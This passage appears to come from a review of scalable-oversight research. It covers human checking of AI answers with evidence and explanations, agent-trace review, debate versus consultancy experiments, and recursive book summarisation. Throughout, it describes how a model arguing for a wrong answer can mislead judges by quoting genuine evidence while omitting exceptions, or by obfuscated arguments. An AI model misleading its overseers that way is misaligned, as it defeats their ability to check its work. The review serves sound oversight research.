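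All three groups were about equally confident in their judgments. The explanation group rated their trust in the system that produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other two groups, though all three groups judged answers of the same quality.

All three groups were about equally accurate on simple fields, such as the location. On fields that required a list or a summary, where a reader has to combine several parts of the article, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but not significantly so. The passage group accepted fewer of these answers than the other groups did, possibly because people rejected an answer when three paragraphs didn't cover all of it. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

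The instructions told participants that the explanations came from a different AI that would check the answer, but the researchers had prompted that model to justify the answer. For some wrong answers, it explained why they were wrong instead. A model asked for an impartial check might have misled fewer people. The timings cover only correct judgments. The researchers also excluded articles for which participants had mostly left the evidence unopened, so ordinary users would probably catch fewer errors than these participants did.

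The articles were also short and written for the general public, and the participants were not experts. Three passages make up a far smaller share of a long contract and are more likely to leave out an exception such as clause 31.7.

### Fact-checking with and without an AI verdict

An earlier experiment shows the same pattern in more detail. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check against Wikipedia, and half of them were true. One group saw only the claim, a second also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, a third saw the claim with an explanation by GPT-3.5 based on those paragraphs, and a fourth saw the claim with both. A fifth group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

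| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

The columns divide the claims by whether GPT-3.5's ordinary, one-sided explanation reached the right verdict, even for the groups that never saw that explanation. Overall, people were almost as accurate with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), but they took two and a half minutes per claim with passages and only one with explanations. However, GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by copying them all.

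Adding the passages to the explanation increased the time to 2.7 minutes. When the explanation was wrong, people who had both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. With 16 people in each group, the study was too small to establish that the explanation made the passages less useful. But in this study, having the passages didn't reliably undo the effect of a wrong explanation. People who spotted a wrong explanation without the passages most often did so because it contradicted itself, which is less likely with newer models.

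*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, separated the parts of an AI fact-check more finely. It used 1,918 sentences from real Gemini responses. An AI checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, its accuracy dropped to 60.5%, while a majority vote of people reached 71.3%.

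The researchers then showed different groups different parts of the checker's work on these difficult sentences. Participants could also search the web. Accuracy clearly improved only when participants saw the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the checker's hidden verdict was right, these participants were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

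People who saw the AI checker's reasoning and verdict as well as the quotations were right up to 86% of the time when the checker was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. This happened even though the screen also showed the quotations and warnings that the checker's verdict could be incorrect. Using the checker's verdict where it was confident, and a majority vote of people with quotations for the remaining cases, gave 91.3% accuracy overall.

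In a later round, after the pool of participants had gained practice, quotations no longer measurably improved accuracy on the difficult sentences. The complete display, with verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than no help. People working without help scored 82.7% on the full set. Practice had presumably made them better at finding evidence themselves.

Warren and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that explanations increased over-reliance. When the AI was wrong about a claim, participants used its verdict 36% of the time with no explanation, 39% with an explanation justifying the verdict, and 32% with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

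Several features of the experiment may account for this. The explanations quoted or summarised parts of two documents that were one click away, so a reader could quickly compare the explanations with the source text. Participants also saw how certain the AI was, and its verdict was wrong for half the claims, so they had good reason to be careful.

Perhaps most important, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, rather than deciding whether the claim was true. In pilot sessions, people asked for a true-or-false judgment had mostly read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to draw attention back to it. Choosing "more research" carried no penalty in the experiment, but it would take time from a reviewer with a deadline. The 36% is therefore not comparable with the 60% from Irons and colleagues. The experiment also used only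 eight claims, so the result may depend on which ones were chosen.

None of the three fact-checking studies found that evidence without a verdict made people worse at spotting errors. Si and colleagues and Jain and colleagues give reason to worry that a verdict with reasons can make people worse at it, even when the evidence is also available. Warren and colleagues suggest that short documents and closely linked explanations can prevent this.

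*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a larger follow-up, tested other kinds of help. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, signs of deception and plans made by AI agents. In one version, people saw a model's three best answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In another, the model divided the question into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high.

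Help barely changed overall accuracy. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the divided question. But on items the model got wrong on its own, people's accuracy fell from about 36% without help to 21% with the three answers and 22% with the divided question. People with help corrected fewer of the model's errors, but offset this by agreeing with more of its right answers. The comparison doesn't prove that the help caused this change, and neither version isolated the effect of showing evidence.

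### Reviewing an agent's work

The record of a web-browsing AI agent's plans, actions and screenshots, usually called a *trace*, is longer than a few passages. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces to find mistakes. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who were somewhat familiar with agents.

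In the first study, participants worked with an agent called Magentic-UI. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got to the right answer. Many participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

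The second study tried three shorter displays of finished tasks. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed sensible, and one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". Others pointed to the supporting evidence on the screen. A sensible process is weak evidence of a right answer, because the agent can visit the correct website and still copy the wrong price.

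The researchers then built a display based on the checklist. It marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants reviewed four answers with this display and four with the original trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the old display and 230 with the new one. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgments) to 77.1% (37 of 48). The number of judgments is small, and the uncertainty ranges for both the time saved and the change in accuracy include zero.

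The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display did not help them catch more of the agent's errors. The two extra correct judgments came from right answers that people had rejected with the old display. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident about it with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old one.

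The green ticks may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so requirements that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick. Participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have made the difference between the displays look smaller. They tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and to miss errors elsewhere.

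### When an explanation makes an answer easier to verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Explaining which factors influenced the AI usually doesn't do this. If a model highlights the words that led it to call a film review positive, the reader can see why it gave that answer but still has to read the review to know whether the answer is right.

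Fok and Weld's main example is a maze like those in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, except that the AI predicts whether there is a way out at all. If the route it highlights is clear, its "yes" is right, but if the route crosses a wall, there may still be another way out. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability.

Fok and Weld add a harder version in which the AI names the nearest of three exits. Drawing the route to that exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. They predict that this explanation would not help much, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit would.

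Verification could help a person who solves 80% of problems alone, even with an AI that solves only 10%. If the explanations let the person recognise every right answer from the AI, and the problems the AI solves are no easier for the person than the others, the pair would solve 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. With an AI that solves 90%, the pair would solve 98%.

Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 results from earlier research. In five, they judged that the explanations made verification possible, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. These include the maze experiments and the timed reading task by Bowman and colleagues. In 21 others, they judged that the explanations did not make verification possible, and the pair did not do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The remaining three were unclear, because people did just as well with only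 the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so it is a weaker test of the argument than a prediction would have been.

The later experiments partly fit the argument. In Irons and colleagues' study, a passage naming the location of the research could show whether the answer was right. The explanation group had only another model's claims to rely on, and accepted most of the wrong answers. The passages worked less well for summaries, which three paragraphs might not be enough to verify. The DeepMind result with practised participants also fits the argument, since quotations save little work for people who can quickly find the same material.

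Making verification possible was not enough to make people catch the AI's errors. Participants in Jain and colleagues' study had the same kind of quotations whether or not they saw the AI's verdict, but they over-relied on the AI only when they also saw its verdict and reasoning. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made evidence easier to reach, but people did not reject more wrong answers. A person who already believes the answer has less reason to look for a fault, as the model of checking effort would predict. Fok and Weld partly allow for this, noting that a person's willingness to engage with an explanation also matters.

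One possible remedy is to show the evidence before the answer. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried this in *VArify*, a tool for food scientists that answers questions from a large database of foods, chemicals and diseases. In a preliminary study with an ordinary chat window, some of the five participants fixated on the chatbot's answer or trusted tables of evidence too much. The new tool summarizes the retrieved evidence before revealing the answer. Users can trace each piece of evidence to the scientific literature and correct the search if it has gone wrong.

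Six people with experience in food science tried the tool. They inspected evidence before seeing the answer, and some used their own knowledge to spot gaps in the database. With so few participants and no comparison group, the study can't show that the tool reduced mistakes. The tool also couldn't help with facts that the search had missed and the user didn't know.

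## Letting opposing models choose the evidence

In most of the systems described so far, the model that gave the answer also chose the evidence for it. Such a model can mislead people without inventing anything. It can quote clause 14.2 of the supply contract, leave out clause 31.7, and pass every check that compares the quotation with the original. Someone who hasn't read the contract wouldn't know to ask for clause 31.7.

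*Debate* adds a second model, which has read the same contract and argues for the opposing answer before a judge. The second model wins if the judge rejects the first model's answer, so its best move is to show the judge clause 31.7. The judge then has to read two clauses and decide how they fit together, instead of searching 400 pages for exceptions. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. The judge can question this model but hears from no opponent.

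### An example with a hidden story

Suppose the input is a 6,000-word story that the judge cannot read, and the question is why Captain Orla turned her ship around. One debater argues that she was afraid of the storm, and the other that she had found out the cargo was stolen. Both can quote the story, and a program highlights each quotation that matches the text exactly, so the judge knows which quotations are genuine.

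The first debater quotes "Orla's hands shook as the black clouds closed over the mast." In consultancy, the judge might stop there, but in debate the opponent quotes the next page, "'I have sailed through worse,' she said, and threw the forged receipt on the table." The first debater replies that Orla was putting on a brave face for her crew, and the opponent asks for a line that supports this. If the first debater offers none, the judge has some evidence that the unquoted pages contain no such line, because a debater who could have won by quoting one would probably have done so.

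Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this method in *AI safety via debate*, basing it on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They also explained how a debate about a huge input can end with a check of one small part. Suppose a model claims that forklifts made 212 trips during the ten-hour warehouse recording, and an opponent says the number is wrong. The model must then give a count for each half of the recording, and the two counts must add up to 212. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and the opponent says which. The model then splits that half, and the process repeats. After ten splits, less than a minute of the recording is left, and the safety manager watches it.

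Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of computational complexity. A judge who can only do quick calculations and hears from one model can settle problems whose answers have a short proof (the class NP). With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory (the class PSPACE), even if solving it directly would take impossibly long. The theorem doesn't show that debate works in practice, because real debaters are not perfect and real judges make mistakes.

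### Six pixels of a digit

Irving and colleagues tried a simple version with handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six random pixels of the pen stroke. Two programs saw the whole digit, and one argued for the right answer while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong answer could choose pixels that made a 4 look like a 9.

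| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar can change its answer | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

For each image, the researchers played the game against all nine wrong digits, and the honest side had to beat every one, so poor choices of digit by the liar don't explain the high results in the last column. Naming a digit first hurt the liar because it could no longer switch to one that fit the pixels already revealed.

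Most of the successful lies passed off other digits as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the stroke. If the digit was a 5 and the liar called it an 8, for example, the honest debater could not show the judge the blank spots where an 8 would have lines.

This experiment compared debate only with random pixels. A later version, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, added a consultant that names an answer and picks all the evidence. The judge saw 4 of an image's 36 squares. With a judge trained only on random squares, the first debater's proposed answer was right 5 to 23 percentage points more often than the consultant's on six sets of images. But averaging the judge's guesses over random squares did almost as well as debate.

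Debate's advantage disappeared when the judge trained on squares that the agents had chosen. For handwritten digits, a judge who also knew the proposed answer reached 94.4% accuracy with consultancy and at most 94.1% with debate. So the opponent in the pixel game may mainly have stopped the other side from exploiting a naive judge. According to the post, random evidence is unusually helpful in these images. A few random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it.

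### Hurried readers

The earliest experiments with text found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, each with up to three quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to choose an answer and could open the story during that time.

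The judges did best when they had the story and the quotations without the arguments, and worst when they had only the story. The two arguments were independent, so neither included criticism of the other's omissions.

The researchers therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). This time they kept the 16 best of 32 judges and gave them five minutes for each judgment. With the story and quotations, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and declined to answer the rest. When they also saw arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the arguments helped.

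### Judges who never see the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used the same collection of stories but did not let judges open them. The debaters were mostly students from New York University's debate team. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software checked against the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

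Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates also took fewer rounds on average (2.7 versus 4.0) and revealed less of the story (3.5% versus 5.8%). The researchers estimate that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said "50%" at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so they would have scored better in consultancies by ignoring the consultant and saying "50%". They chose the right answer in 74% of consultancies, but lost many points when they were confident and wrong.

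The two groups were not perfectly comparable, because the researchers added consultancy several months after the debates began and the participants changed over that time. Judges also learned the right answer after each session, as in Bowman and colleagues' reading experiment.

### How often the consultant is wrong

The 74% depends on how often the consultant argued for the wrong answer, which Michael and colleagues set at half the time. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge in 40% of sessions, so judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest consultants to average 74% overall. If the consultant were honest in nine sessions out of ten and judges were as accurate with each kind of consultant as before, they would be right 85% of the time, slightly more often than in debates.

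Debate would still have an advantage in the case that matters most, when a consultant would argue for a wrong answer. Judges accepted 40% of the wrong answers that consultants argued for, but picked the wrong answer in only 16% of debates. However, they would also reject a few more right answers with debate than with consultants.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to using judge accuracy for this comparison at all. If a model is nearly always truthful, a judge who believes everything it says will be very accurate, even though there is no oversight. They propose measuring how much an agent gains by telling the truth:

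ln(p₁) − ln(p₀)

Here p₁ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the agent argues for it, and p₀ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the agent argues for that instead. The agent gains 0.29 by being honest if these are 0.8 and 0.6, and nothing if they are equal. On a similar measure, debate did best in a small test with 100 school maths problems, and consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone.

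### Models as debaters and judges

When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much of the story per round as people did in debates, and 35% of what it quoted had already appeared. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. When a GPT-4 consultant did so, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer.

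Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used the same kind of hidden story and checked each quotation against the text. Debate helped both human judges and weaker language models acting as judges more than consultancy did, and judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

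*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended this to nine kinds of task, with 128 questions each. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. In three of the tasks, only the debaters had an article containing the answer, and the judge could use a tool to check whether their quotations came from it. On these tasks, judges did better with debate than with consultancy or no help, but no better than a judge who read the article.

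Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, as a real assistant would. In consultancy, the judge was as likely to believe the model when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones, the same trade-off the human results suggest.

### Why the experiments disagree

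*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists three explanations that Michael and colleagues gave for doing better than the earlier experiments: their judges couldn't read the story, debates lasted as long as the judge wanted, and judges could ask questions.

Access to the story probably accounts for much of the difference. Parrish and colleagues gave their judges five minutes with the text, so the arguments had to be more useful than spending that time reading. Michael and colleagues' judges depended on the debaters for what they knew about the story. Kenton and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since debate helped judges who didn't have the article but did no better than letting them read it. An overseer should therefore probably read a ten-page contract, while debate is more promising for a file that nobody has time to read.

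The evidence on longer debates is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that changing the number of rounds made little difference to model judges. Michael and colleagues studied human judges, and a quarter of the wrong verdicts in their debates came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait one more round after the opening statements and after any change of mind.

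Parrish and colleagues' quotations were genuine too, and the judge could click on one to see its place in the story, so fake quotations don't explain why the early experiments failed. Checks become essential once the judge cannot open the text. Without them, the storm debater could invent a line in which Orla admits that she was afraid.

Skill also matters, as the difference between GPT-4 and the student debaters suggests. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that training models to win debates against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. But when Wen and colleagues trained a single model to win people's approval, its errors became harder to find. Adding an opponent seems to change what training rewards, though the training also makes a dishonest debater more skilled.

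### Describing an image to a judge who cannot see it

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) tested debate on questions about images. Two models that could see the image first answered each question independently. When their answers differed, each model described the image and defended its answer for two rounds, and a judge model that could read only text chose an answer. The table shows accuracy on these disputed questions, which came from three benchmarks.

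| Method | Molmo-O | Molmo-D | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on its own | 30.7% | 37.7% | 45.2% | 55.0% |
| Consultancy | 46.5% | 51.7% | 55.3% | 59.9% |
| Debate | 59.3% | 58.7% | 58.6% | 60.5% |

Debate beat consultancy by 12.8 points for the weakest model but by only 0.6 for the strongest. This may be partly because a weak model usually debated a better one, so the judge could choose the better model's answer. The judge was also a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason, while the debaters had about seven billion parameters each. Once it had a description, the judge may have solved some of the mathematical problems better than the debaters did.

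A description does not give a judge the kind of evidence that a checked quotation does. If one debater reports a green light and the other a red one, a judge who cannot look can only assess the style and consistency of their accounts. Irving and colleagues make the same point with a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden.

Their remedy is to let the judge see a tiny part of the image. In a game for human players, two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each can reveal one pixel. Suppose the honest player says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the opponent says it is grass. The honest player can reply that grass would also be green just above or below the spot. If the opponent denies this, revealing one pixel can settle the dispute. The players rarely need to reveal anything, because a player who doesn't challenge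 a claim about a pixel in effect concedes it. Irving and colleagues found it very hard to lie successfully in this game, but they had played it only informally.

### Citing frames in scam videos

*Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents a system for deciding whether a YouTube video is a scam. A "prosecution" model argues that the video is a scam and a "defence" model argues that it isn't. Each makes an opening statement and a rebuttal, and must cite numbered frames or quote the title, description or transcript. A program checks that each quotation is word for word and that each frame exists. It doesn't check that the frame shows what the debater claims, so the judge model also gets the frames and the text.

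One test video offered people who liked, subscribed and commented a chance to win a $50 gift card. The prosecution quoted this as a request for action in return for a reward, a common feature of scams. The defence answered that the video asked for no payment or passwords. Both sides cited the same words from the video, and the judge correctly decided that the offer was an ordinary giveaway.

The researchers trained the debaters and the judge, and compared the resulting system with the same eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same videos without debates. Overall accuracy on 1,324 test videos rose only from 92.7% to 93.4%. False alarms on harmless videos that looked suspicious fell from 7.6% to 4.4%, but the system also caught slightly fewer scams, 85.3% instead of 87.4%. About half of the reduction in false alarms remained when the trained judge decided without a debate, so some of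 the reduction came from the training itself. Without any training, letting the model debate itself increased these false alarms from 34.8% to 39.6%.

Wang and colleagues also measured the harm that one-sided evidence can do. They took videos that a judge had classified correctly and added an argument for the wrong verdict, based on genuine quotations and frames. The untrained model GLM-4.1V changed 57.6% of its correct verdicts, but only 10.5% when it was also given the other side's argument and both rebuttals. For Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, the figures were 8.4% and 1.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had little to gain, since they changed fewer than 1% of their verdicts after a one-sided argument, and adding the other side's case did not help them.

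### What both sides leave out

An opponent can expose a missing passage only after finding it. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, or about 11 of 24, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. The debaters were experienced and had access to the whole story.

Having two readers helps less than it seems to. Suppose each debater has a 20% chance of overlooking clause 31.7, independently of the other. The chance that both overlook it is only 4%. But the debater arguing that the buyer can leave won't mention the clause even after finding it, so the judge won't learn of it if the opponent misses it, which happens 20% of the time. The judge may then be more confident than without a debate, because the opponent raised no exception.

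Michael and colleagues expect the honest side to miss less evidence as debaters improve. In consultancy, 52% of wrong verdicts involved a judge who could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant would probably hide it better. This is a good reason to prefer debate, but debate doesn't help when both debaters are copies of one model and misread the same clause. An overseer could still check a random sample of the pages that neither side quoted.

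Opponents may also agree on a wrong answer. Adhikari and Lapata held no debate in such cases, so their method could not correct these errors. In one version of *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, both agents could propose the same answer, and they often did. When they agreed, neither gained anything by revealing useful squares. A judge who saw only the squares they revealed recognised about 58% of the digits, slightly fewer than with random squares.

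### Claims that no short quotation can settle

A few lines may not convey what a whole story means. Michael and colleagues chose questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, yet judges did well after seeing 3.5% of the text. The researchers blamed only a few errors on answers that the story left implicit or on slight differences in meaning. However, each question had only two possible answers, and the stories were short enough for the debaters to know thoroughly.

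Aggregate claims are harder to judge. If the claim is that most complaints in a company's file concern late delivery, each side can quote twenty genuine complaints that support its answer, and the judge still won't know which kind is more common. The splitting method could settle this if both sides had to state exact counts. It works less well for the overall tone of a book, which isn't the sum of the tones of its chapters. The hidden-story experiments tested neither kind of claim in a large archive.

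### When the judge lacks knowledge rather than access

When an article is hidden from the judge, a debater may be able to settle the question with one quotation. In other cases, the judge can see everything but cannot follow the reasoning. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that experiments with hidden text are a poor guide to these cases. When Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters, in tasks such as maths and logic, debate helped weaker judges little or not at all.

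A dishonest debater may also make an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater cannot find a short reply, a problem known as *obfuscated arguments*. Quotations cannot refute such an argument, even if people can inspect every step.

Debate can still help people when nothing is hidden from them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technical developments. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% after it, while in consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

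The rise in accuracy after debate is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison with consultancy is weaker evidence because the debate group started well below the consultancy group, and with only 80 to 90 people in each, chance could explain a nine-point difference in final accuracy. Combining several people's answers after the debate, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy.

Debate did not reliably help the model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that tests debate with human judges and then replaces them with a cheap model to save time could therefore lose the benefit without noticing.

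Letting models switch answers may work better than making them defend opposing answers throughout. Jiang and colleagues told two models that disagreed to find the exact point in dispute and to adopt the other's answer if the evidence supported it. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. But the method assumes that both models are honestly looking for the right answer, so it gives little protection against a deceptive one.

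*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why debate succeeds in some cases and fails in others. In the experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge could see the whole problem. Adding the critic clearly helped in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

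In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat what the critic said without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can test for both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a critic.

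The critic's first statement provided almost all the benefit. Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference to the judge, so for these tasks a single independent critique did about as well as a debate and used fewer resources.

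## Dividing the input and using models as checkers

In a debate, the judge depends on the passages the two sides choose to quote. An overseer can instead divide the input into pieces short enough for a person to read, then check the model's work on each piece. The overseer can also give the whole input to a second model and have it check the first model's report.

### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI tested dividing the input on novels when its model GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words, and GPT-3 summarised each passage. A program then joined neighbouring summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and GPT-3 summarised each group. This continued until one summary of the book remained, usually after three rounds of joining.

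People judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step, which was either a passage from the book or a set of shorter summaries. Reading a passage and choosing the better of two summaries took about four minutes, while reading a whole book took more than 12 hours.

At four minutes each, judging all 200 passages would still take about 13 hours. Several people could share the work and finish sooner, but the total would stay the same. Division saves labour if people judge only some of the steps, as they did when training this model, or if they want to check one statement. A reader can trace a sentence from the final summary down through the levels to the original passage, reading a few thousand words instead of 100,000. But if the summary leaves out an event, the reader has no sentence to trace back to it.

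Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the model's final summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, but their average score was well below that of human-written summaries.

Models have improved a great deal since 2021, but human summaries still had an advantage in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models. Raters scored human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness. They found GPT-5.4's and Claude's summaries more coherent than the human ones, so a summary that reads better isn't necessarily more accurate.

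Wu and colleagues' raters gave the whole-book summaries lower scores than any individual step, because errors accumulate from step to step. If each step preserves a fact 95% of the time, four steps preserve it only 81% of the time.

The model's overall conclusion can also be wrong even when every step is right. Suppose that in chapter 2 of a mystery novel, Dr Hale is the only guest who signs the visitors' book with his left hand. The passage is mostly about a quarrel at dinner, so its summary reasonably leaves out the signature. In the last chapter, the book ends with the detective explaining that the murderer was left-handed. The summary of that chapter correctly reports that the detective names nobody. From these summaries, the model concludes that the murderer's identity remains unknown. Someone who compares each summary with its input will approve them all, but anyone who has read the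 book closely will know that Dr Hale was the murderer.

Wu and colleagues found a real case in *Pride and Prejudice*. A character asks for the heroine's "hand", and the rest of the chapter makes clear he wants to dance. The model had only the short passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage.

Summaries of contracts can go wrong in the same way. A model that summarises page 287 without having seen clause 14.2 may leave out clause 31.7, because 31.7 only suspends a clause the model hasn't read.

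The model received earlier summaries along with each passage, but these couldn't help with a detail they had left out. Wu and colleagues suggest letting people consult the original text when they judge a higher-level summary. Even then, someone judging a summary of the last chapter would need a reason to look in chapter 2. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so developers no longer have to divide it for the model, but the person checking the result has no more time than before.

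### One step of an argument at a time

William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge a claim about a text when each person saw only a small part of the argument for it. One expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the smaller claims.

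Each judge then saw a single step, such as one smaller claim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The researchers accepted the main claim only if every step passed. This method is called *factored evaluation*.

Judges' estimates for the same steps varied widely, so the verdict depended heavily on the rule the researchers used to combine them. Under one rule, 90% of the claims that passed were true, but only 38% of the true claims passed. Under another, 60% of the claims that passed were true, not much better than the 49% in the whole set. Few rules worked well, and the researchers could identify which ones only after seeing the results. These figures are all uncertain because the set had only 49 claims.

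In one analysis, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None showed that the reviewer was excited about the politics, and in fact the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, so had no way to point out the gap.

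As with the conference schedule, every extra step also gives judges another chance to reject a true claim. For a book summary with 220 steps, judges who correctly approved 99% of sound steps would approve a flawless summary only 11% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore concludes that division helps only if it makes each check easier by enough to offset the extra chances of error.

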